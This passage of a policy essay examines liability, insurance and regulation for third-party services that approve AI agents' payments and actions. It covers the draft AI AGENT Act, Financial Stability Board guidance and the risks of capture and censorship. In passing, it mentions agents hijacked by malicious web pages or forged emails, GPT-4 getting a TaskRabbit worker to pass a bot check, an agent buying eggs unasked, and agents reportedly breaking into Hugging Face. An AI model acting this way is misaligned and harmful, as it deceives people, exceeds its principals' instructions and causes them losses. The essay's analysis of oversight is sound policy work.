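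"Largely settled" seems too confident. The agents in the CFPB's examples are people, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Liability is even harder to determine when an agent is hijacked. The CFPB's comments on Regulation Z treat a purchase as unauthorized if someone initiates it through fraud. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into buying a $900 gift card for a thief, the customer could argue that the thief initiated the purchase, while the issuer could argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The customer would owe at most $50 if the first argument succeeded and $900 if the second did.

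Banks are trying to make customers pay. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that terms Wells Fargo introduced on 24 November make customers responsible for what their AI agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. Several other large US banks have recently tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. A bank can't use a contract to raise a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers, so such terms matter most if the transfer counts as authorized. They may also discourage customers with a good case from complaining.

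*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that in June Kaitlin Asrow, the state's acting financial regulator, expressed interest in keeping long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows.

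### What a merchant would have to prove

A merchant facing a chargeback over the filter would have to show that the shopper authorized the purchase, even though the shopper never visited its website. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to keep using fraud controls that block agents. Signed mandates, such as those in Google's protocol, could provide that proof. Suresh says that without a mandate, the outcome of the dispute is uncertain, and issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

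A mandate would help honest merchants most against customers who approved a purchase and then blamed the agent. It is less useful when it doesn't cover the point in dispute. In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveller set, but the connection leaves an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that they never authorized an unusable ticket, though no limit in the mandate ruled it out.

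Goodwin expects courts to settle such disputes between users and agent companies case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Following those rules probably protects a company from network fines, but a customer can still sue it if its agent exceeded the customer's instructions.

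At The Clearing House's annual banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney took the firmer position that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. That is one official's opinion, not a rule, but the flight example shows its appeal. The provider could add a check on connection times once and protect every traveller, while each traveller would have to think of it themselves. The argument is weaker if the traveller typed the wrong date, because making the provider pay for that would remove the traveller's reason to read the booking before approving it.

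In April 2026, American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection, which commits it to back purchases that registered agents make for its cardholders. Suresh points out that this doesn't settle what losses the merchant has to absorb when the dispute is over the agent's behaviour rather than fraud.

These protections may not apply if the agent pays another way. FBT Gibbons notes that stablecoin payments made through x402 settle immediately and give the buyer no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a payment, but usually do so only when a court or government agency requires it. If a shopper lets an agent choose how to pay, that choice may therefore determine whether the shopper can get the money back.

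### Three things an approval could mean

Outside payments, an approval could be a guarantee, a safe harbour or only evidence. The choice affects who pays for harm and who has a reason to prevent it.

With a **guarantee**, the service pays if it approves a harmful action. This is closest to a card issuer's promise to pay the merchant. The service has a strong reason to check each request, and it can charge for the risk. If 1 in 100,000 approved payments led to a $48,000 loss, covering those losses would cost 48 cents per payment, before other expenses. But a guarantee gives operators less reason to supervise their agents, and those with the worst agents would be the most eager to buy it. The service could reduce both problems by making operators pay 10% of each loss and charging more to those with bad records.

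A **safe harbour** protects an operator that asked for approval, told the truth and followed the decision. US law already gives banks something similar for business payments. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, a bank and a business can agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound by the payment even if nobody there authorized it.

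A safe harbour would give operators a reason to request authorization, but less reason to question an approval. If the authorization service also had no liability, it could win customers by approving more requests, and injured parties would bear the resulting losses. The good-faith condition helps a little, because an operator that knew an email was forged shouldn't gain protection by sending the request anyway.

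If an approval is **evidence only**, the loss falls where ordinary law would put it. The operator still has full reason to be careful, and perhaps slightly more because a court may later read the record. The service loses only customers and reputation when it is wrong. A tool's owner also has little reason to delay an action for a record that won't compensate anyone.

| Meaning of approval | Who pays for a bad one | Who gains a reason to take care | Who loses one |
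|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The service, up to any agreed limit | The service | The operator |
| Safe harbour | The injured party, unless the service is also liable | The operator, but only until it has asked | The operator after approval |
| Evidence only | Whoever would have paid anyway | The operator, slightly | Nobody in law, though staff may relax after an approval |

A guarantee to the tool's owner could also work as a liability shift. Suppose a company that hosts customer databases could recover its losses from the service only if the company had waited for a valid permit before letting the agent in. It would then have the same kind of reason to install an enforcement point that shops had for installing chip readers. Someone would first have to get database hosts, operators and services to agree to that rule, as the card networks did with banks and merchants.

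### The supplier payment, with forged bank details

Now suppose the email to the accounts agent was forged. The finance manager signed the change of bank details without phoning the supplier, and the service approved both the change and the $48,000 payment. The thief has withdrawn the money. The company will normally still owe the supplier for the packaging, so it may have to pay the $48,000 again.

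The bank probably won't refund the payment. Regulation E protects consumer accounts, so it doesn't cover the company's. Under Article 4A, the company is responsible for the payment if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. If the company and the bank had made the service's permit part of that procedure, the permit would help the bank defend itself, and the company would have paid for a check that made its money harder to recover.

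Under a guarantee with a 10% share for the operator, the service would pay $43,200 and the company would lose $4,800. The service would also have a reason to look for grounds to refuse payment. If the manager had ticked a box to confirm phoning the supplier but had not made the call, the service could refuse to pay because of the false statement. The contract should therefore specify which statements the guarantee depends on.

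The change of bank details is harder to guarantee than the payment. If a clerk pays the same supplier another $30,000 a week later through the ordinary bank login, that money goes to the thief too. The service didn't review the second payment, but it approved the change that misdirected it. The service could cover payments to the new account for 30 days, up to a fixed total, as long as the company confirmed the details with the supplier during that time.

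A safe harbour would do little for the company here, because the company lost its own money and the only claim against it is the supplier's bill. If asking for approval excused the company from paying that bill, the loss would fall on a supplier that had no say in choosing the service and may have done nothing wrong. A safe harbour makes more difference when an agent harms outsiders or breaks a regulation, but it also leaves innocent people without compensation in those cases.

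If the company has only evidence, it bears the $48,000 loss and has to look for someone to sue. The records would show that the new account number came from an outside email and that the manager saw it before signing. They might support a claim against the agent's developer, or against the supplier if the thief had broken into the supplier's mailbox. But they would also show that the manager approved the change, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than it recovered.

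The guarantee seems best for this payment. The service knows the largest possible loss before it answers, and $4,800 is still a good reason for the manager to pick up the phone.

### Losses larger than the service

The loss from a fraudulent card payment is usually no more than the amount charged, and the networks can often return the money. An agent that publishes a hospital's patient records may do great harm without spending anything. An agent that changes the settings of factory equipment could injure someone. The service could pay compensation in either case, but it couldn't undo the harm.

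It might not have enough money to pay, either. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from an approval is

p × min(L, A)

where p is the chance that the action causes the harm, L is the size of the loss and A is the value of the service's assets. Suppose a leak exposes a million patients and compensation comes to $500 each, or $500 million. A service with $20 million would face only 4% of that loss. It would have too little financial reason to prevent the leak, even with a contract that promised to pay for everything. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A large company could deliberately put its approval business in that position by running it through a small subsidiary.

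Fees wouldn't fill the gap. At one cent per approval, the service would need 50 billion approvals to set aside $500 million, even if it had no other costs.

A cap makes the service's promise to pay more honest. Each permit could state the most the service would pay if the approval was wrong, such as $50,000 for a supplier payment or $1 million for a large export of customer data. The owner of the database could refuse any permit with too low a cap. The operator should remain liable for losses above the cap. Otherwise, neither company would have to pay in full for the worst accidents.

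A service can back its promise to pay with reserves, but these are expensive for rare losses. If it has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $50 million, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, but it must keep the full $50 million available in case the loss comes this year. Insurance is cheaper if many services share the risk. A hundred such services would have about one loss a year on average, so each could pay $500,000 plus a share of the insurer's costs.

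That works only if the losses are mostly independent. One flaw in a popular model could cause harmful actions at hundreds of companies on the same day, and several services might approve them for the same reason. If ten services each had to pay $50 million, the insurer would owe $500 million after collecting $50 million in premiums that year. It would need large reserves of its own, or would limit what it paid for any single cause.

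Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, so an operator can't assume that its ordinary business policy covers harm by an agent. But some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering specialist cover in 2025, through the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Neither development shows that an approval service could buy cover for a disaster, especially one that affected many operators at once.

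An insurer would also have few past disasters to base its prices on. It could instead base them on the service's controls, for example by charging less if two people must approve the erasure of backups. The insurer would lose money if those controls failed, so it might test them more seriously than a customer would. But insurance also protects the service from the costs of its own mistakes, so the service should still pay part of every claim.

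Limiting the action may be more useful than limiting the payout. If an agent can export at most 500 patient records, and the service counts repeated exports towards that total, compensation at $500 per record would come to $250,000. A service with $20 million could afford to guarantee that.

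## Could regulators rely on such a service, and who should run it?

Regulators already make payment companies enforce rules on money laundering and sanctions, so they could probably use those companies to limit what agents buy. Regulators would find it harder to rely on an approval service for other actions, because websites and software companies have little reason to wait for its approval. Whoever ran the service would learn a great deal about other people's business and could block their agents.

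### The case for starting with money

The fullest argument for using payments this way is *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post by Peter Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog. The post gives Denton's personal view, not the Bank's policy.

Denton first argues that governments can influence who trains the largest AI models because advanced chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and their supply is concentrated. But giving a model access to tools after training can make it much more capable and takes few extra chips. Money may be one of the most important tools, because an agent can use it to rent computers, buy advertising or hire people, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep bots out.

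Financial activity has the same four properties as chips. It is quantifiable, so a rule can cap it, and concentrated, because most payments go through a limited number of banks and networks. Those companies can detect a payment and exclude a customer. Denton suggests five measures, shown here with invented examples for the accounts agent from earlier sections.

| Denton's measure | What it could mean for the accounts agent |
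|---|---|
| Mandatory registration of wallets that agents control | The company registers the account the agent pays from |
| Tighter management of software connections | The bank gives the agent its own connection, which it can restrict or cut |
| Limits on purpose, number or value of payments | The agent may pay only suppliers, up to $60,000 a day |
| Flagging and escalation of unusual activity | A payment to a new account goes to a person |
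| Powers, prepared in advance, to deny service in high-risk situations | An authority can tell banks to stop payments by every agent built on a hijacked product |

These extra limits would apply only to agents, so people would keep their present financial freedom. Authorities could relax the limits if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated. Banks and card networks could apply all of the measures without a new approval service.

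The weakest part of the argument is Denton's claim that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by exploiting vulnerabilities in its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A spending limit would not have stopped them. Spending limits also don't prevent small mistakes. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking, and a cap low enough to prevent that would block most grocery orders.

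Agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid the banks. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, so authorities can watch the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers may also become chokepoints. This monitoring works for an agent that has to pay wages or rent, but it works less well if agents earn stablecoins from other agents and spend them on computing, because the money might never reach an exchange.

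### Where the idea comes from

Denton draws the measures partly from Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), who in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* call for shared systems outside the agent that shape how it deals with the world. Such systems would link actions to a responsible person, govern interactions, and detect and undo harm. The paper proposes, for example, an "oversight layer" that lets an outside party monitor an agent and step in. An approval service would be a strict version of this layer, because the action couldn't start until the outside party approved it.

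The argument about concentration comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that a state with authority over the central hubs of a global network can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has been used in both ways. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions.

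Chokepoints can weaken once people expect governments to use them. After Western countries imposed sanctions in 2014, Russia built a domestic card payment system. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in 2022, cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country. A government that used an approval service to punish foreign companies would give other countries a similar reason to build their own.

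Agent actions outside payments also have no obvious hub to pass through. For example, when the accounts agent changes the supplier's details, that change may never leave the company's own server.

### Why would a website ask for a permit?

A merchant asks the card issuer to approve a payment because it wants to be paid, but a website usually gains nothing by demanding a permit from an AI agent and may lose customers.

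Suppose a company that hosts databases makes $1 profit on each agent job. One job in 10,000 leaks records and costs outsiders $10,000, an average of $1 per job. If the company required permits, it would lose 10% of its jobs to competitors but prevent half of the harm from the rest. For each job it originally had, it would give up 10 cents of profit to save other people 45 cents. That would be good for society, but the company has no financial reason to require permits.

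A legal duty could change this. A duty on operators is easy to write, but a regulator would mostly discover violations after something went wrong. A duty on tool owners works better because they can refuse an agent that has no permit, and their competitors would have to refuse it too. The duty should cover only a few dangerous actions at first, such as bulk exports of personal data, because checking every tool call would be very expensive for small websites.

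**Insurance conditions** need no new law. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international financial body, Erik P points out that insurers in aviation, car-making and industry already require proof of certain controls before they provide cover. An insurer could similarly refuse to pay for any agent transfer above $25,000 that lacked a permit. But such conditions would bind only companies that buy this cover, and insurers have little financial reason to prevent harm above the policy limit or to people with no claim.

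**Procurement rules** use the government's power as a customer. Senator Mark Warner's legislative agenda (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation*, 2026) includes a ban on federal purchases of AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. A similar rule could require permits for agents that work on government databases. Suppliers might then offer the same controls to other customers, though those customers would not have to use them.

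**Refusal by large platforms** would probably be fastest. If the biggest cloud companies rejected dangerous commands without a permit, most operators would have to get one. But the platforms could also use the rule against competing agents. Goodman (2026), a law professor, warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that agents could let platforms control what people do, much as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. Goodman also considers independent agents a possible counterweight to the platforms, but a permit rule written by the platforms could block those agents.

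A legal duty on tool owners seems the best of these options for dealing with harm to outsiders, while insurance seems the most realistic starting point for an operator's own losses.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill on agents' access to websites, wouldn't require anyone to approve agents' actions individually. Senator Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. According to the Senate record, he introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

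The U.S. Senate discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let consumers appoint an agent to shop, post or manage their settings on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to let the agent act on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would have 180 days to evaluate the registration and could accept the provider's own statement that it complied.

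The draft bans agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense or acting against the user's reasonable expectations, and it requires them to keep real-time records of their actions. These duties fall on the agent and its provider, so a breach would usually be discovered after the action. The draft also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for limited, revocable permission and for communicating in real time when that permission is withdrawn. An approval service could use those standards, but the draft doesn't create such a service.

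It could even make a private approval scheme harder to impose. A platform may set security standards only as far as reasonably necessary to address a threat, and its terms must be fair and nondiscriminatory. A platform might be able to cite fraud to justify requiring permits for changes to bank details, but requiring one for every action would be hard to reconcile with giving agents access on the same terms as human users, who need no permits.

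Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the discussion draft of the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. It would instead have an interagency group develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

### What financial regulators have considered

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, asked for comments on 12 practices for the use of AI by banks and other financial firms. It said the practices were not an international standard and didn't prescribe one approach (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

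TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft called real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that it also recommended access systems that grant, change or revoke permissions in real time based on an agent's behaviour. These systems are a form of runtime control, but a bank could run them itself.

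Some respondents wanted the FSB to go further. MSP Advisory complained that the FSB identified the risks of agents precisely but relied on weak tools. Erik P compared agents to cash machines, where a withdrawal from another bank's machine needs separate checks during the transaction. He asked for similar checks on the identity, provenance, consent, authorization and liability behind each agent action, with a receipt to settle responsibility afterwards.

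GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* asked for the institution to make an explicit decision before AI takes any consequential action. The decision would come from outside the model but inside the bank, so it wouldn't be third-party authorization. Both respondents have an interest in the outcome. Erik P has patent applications in related areas, and GOLDAi's founder has a prototype and a pending patent on parts of the design.

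The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, and to oversee riskier uses more closely, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Each firm still chooses its own triggers, and its own manager could give the approval.

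In January 2026, NIST also requested information on agent security, including ways to constrain and monitor the environments where agents operate. The request imposed no duties.

The EU's AI Act contains a narrow approval rule. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, the organisation using it generally may not act on the match until at least two qualified people, who can work for that organisation, have separately confirmed it. The rule is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A paper attached to GOLDAi's response reports that the EU has delayed these requirements for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027.

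None of these texts requires an independent approver. A regulator that wanted one would need new legal powers or would have to persuade banks, insurers and platforms to require one by contract.

### Agents on private machines and from abroad

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on a home computer. The agent then doesn't need a cloud provider, and no AI company can pause its tool calls. The draft AI AGENT Act would treat people who run agents for themselves as providers, so they would have to register too. Many probably wouldn't know about this requirement, and criminals would ignore it.

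Control still works when an agent needs something from someone else. A bank can refuse a payment from an unregistered agent, wherever the agent's model runs. But if the agent, its tools and its data are all on one person's machine, there is no outside party to demand a permit.

Agents can also pretend to be people. As Davis Wright Tremaine reads it, the bill gives agents a separate "door" into a platform but doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and enters as the user. Denton's extra limits for agents also work only if the bank knows that an agent is paying. If access for agents is slower and has lower limits, honest users will be tempted to let their agents enter as them instead. A legal rule could make operators fully liable for losses when they disguise an agent, though that would deter companies more than thieves.

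A German bank could demand a permit from a Brazilian company's agent, but somebody would have to decide whether a Brazilian approval service was strict enough to issue it. Governments could recognise each other's licences and publish their minimum rules in a machine-readable form like Mavračić's Policy Cards, which name the jurisdictions they cover. If the standards differed, operators would move to the most lenient recognised country, so the German bank should be able to demand a second approval for the riskiest actions.

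### Four possible owners

Denton leaves open who should hold authority over agents' payments. A central bank might control emergency powers, a consumer regulator might register wallets, and industry might set standards for software connections. Or a new authority could do all of this. There are at least four options for an approval service that covers other actions.

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
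|---|---|---|
| Public body | It doesn't need to please operators | It loses no money when it approves harm |
| Industry network | Contracts can bind every member | Members can write rules that exclude rivals |
| Licensed competitors | Operators can leave a slow or intrusive service | Services may compete by being lenient |
| Firm the operator chooses and pays | It is quick to set up and can learn the operator's business | It has the same reason to be lenient, with no licence to lose |

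The US background check for gun sales shows how a **public approver** can work. Before handing over a gun, a licensed dealer must check the buyer through an FBI system, which returns "proceed", "delay" or "deny". Skipping the check is a crime. But if no final answer arrives within three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer complete the sale. In 2015, a man who should have failed the check bought a pistol after that deadline and used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. Federal law also exempts private sellers who aren't in the gun business, so some buyers avoid the check. An approval service for agents would have the same problems if it allowed actions when no answer arrived in time or covered only some tools.

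An **industry network** could start with the members and contracts that card companies already have. The planned know-your-agent framework would be a natural base for payments. For databases and servers, someone would have to persuade competing software companies to accept a common rulebook, and the largest would probably have the most influence over its contents.

The best-known defence of **licensed competition** is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the paper on agent infrastructure, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They propose that governments set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. Competition would encourage cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke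 the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

To rely on such a service, a government would need results it can measure. Fraud rates might be enough for small payments, but for rare disasters the government would have to rely partly on tests that plant harmful requests to see whether the service blocks them.

### When the customer pays the judge

Credit-rating agencies show the risk of having operators pay the service that approves their agents' actions. Until the 1970s, investors mostly paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, and those companies could switch to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models were also poor, so who paid them can't explain the whole failure.

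An approval service would face the same pressure. Suppose it earns $200,000 a year from an operator, and each refusal carries a 0.5% chance that the operator will leave. Refusing the $48,000 supplier payment costs the service an expected $1,000. If there is a 1% chance that the bank details are forged, approving the payment costs it an expected $480, even if it covers the full loss. The service loses less by approving, although a day's delay would cost the company only about $10.50.

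Under the draft AI AGENT Act, the FTC could not recognise a body that certifies agents if it gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. This independence rule seems too weak. A certifier with three clients that each provided a third of its income would pass, even though it would have a strong financial reason not to upset any of them.

A better remedy is to stop the operator from choosing the service. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally picked and paid their own auditor. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their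 pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

Random assignment would remove much of the pressure on services to be fast and convenient, and that pressure is the main benefit of competition. A regulator could compromise by letting operators choose a service for routine actions and assigning one for the few actions that could do great harm.

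Credit ratings also show the risk of regulators relying on a private judgment. US rules once used ratings to decide which bonds some institutions could hold, so companies needed a good rating to sell to those institutions, whether or not investors trusted it. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. If a permit became legal proof that an AI agent's action was safe, operators would look for the permit that was easiest to get. Regulators should treat a permit as one of several required controls, and keep the power to punish an operator even when it had a permit.

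### Would it watch everything agents do?

An approval service could learn about a company's business, and about people's health, politics and relationships if they used personal agents for most of their errands. The access that lets the service stop harmful actions would also make it useful to a government for mass surveillance.

The service can handle less data by exempting low-risk actions, accepting hashes in place of some details, and storing only a hash of the full record, which the operator keeps. The FBI must destroy identifying information about gun buyers within 24 hours of approving them. The draft AI AGENT Act would bar agents from using personal data for advertising or profiling, and a licence could impose the same limit on approvers.

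Each of these privacy measures has a drawback. If a service deletes its records within a day, it can't detect harm spread over several weeks, and its operators can learn little from its mistakes. Hashes hide an account number but not the fact that somebody contacted a cancer clinic at 2 a.m. Having several competing services would keep any one of them from holding all the records, though courts could still order all of them to disclose what they hold. The privacy objection seems strong enough to rule out compulsory approval for ordinary personal errands.

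### Could one company control the market?

Concentration helps enforcement, but it can also let a company overcharge. In September 2024, the US Justice Department sued Visa, alleging that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in debit card payments. According to the complaint, Visa's network handled more than 60% of US debit transactions, and Visa earned over $7 billion a year in fees from them. The department alleges that Visa penalised merchants and banks that used rival networks, and paid technology companies not to compete. Visa denies breaking the law. In June 2025, a federal judge let the case go forward without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

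An approval network could become dominant in the same way. Websites would accept permits from the service that most agents used, and operators would join the service that most websites accepted. A common permit format would help prevent this, as long as websites had to accept permits from any licensed service. Operators would also need a way to move their mandates and history to a competitor. Having several services would make Denton's chokepoint less convenient, since an authority would have to give an emergency order to 20 services instead of one. That is probably acceptable, because software can deliver 20 orders about as fast as one.

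### Could it become a private censor?

In July 2025, the online game shop Steam removed some adult games and banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors and card networks. Another shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest.

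It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required restrictions on the shops, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors and their banks, and the processors had then cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Game developers had no clear place to appeal. Visa's ban on wholesale refusals by issuers would not have helped them, because the pressure came through the companies that serve the shops.

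Payment companies can reply that they are private businesses and that nobody should have to help sell a game about rape. That position is reasonable for a company with many competitors, but much weaker for an approver that people must use by law, because its refusal would work like a ban that no legislature had passed.

A compulsory service should therefore be able to refuse an action only for reasons on a published list, such as a forged instruction, a breach of the operator's mandate or a specific illegal act. The list shouldn't include damage to the service's reputation. Governments would also try to add reasons, so changing the list should require legislation rather than an informal request from an official.

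The AI AGENT Act draft offers a model for handling refusals, although it covers access to platforms rather than individual actions. A platform that denied access on security or privacy grounds would have to give the agent's provider a reason and report the denial to the FTC, which would publish a redacted version of the report. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, and the FTC could overturn an arbitrary refusal. That period is reasonable when an agent wants access to a new platform, but far too long when it needs to pay a supplier's invoice due the same day.
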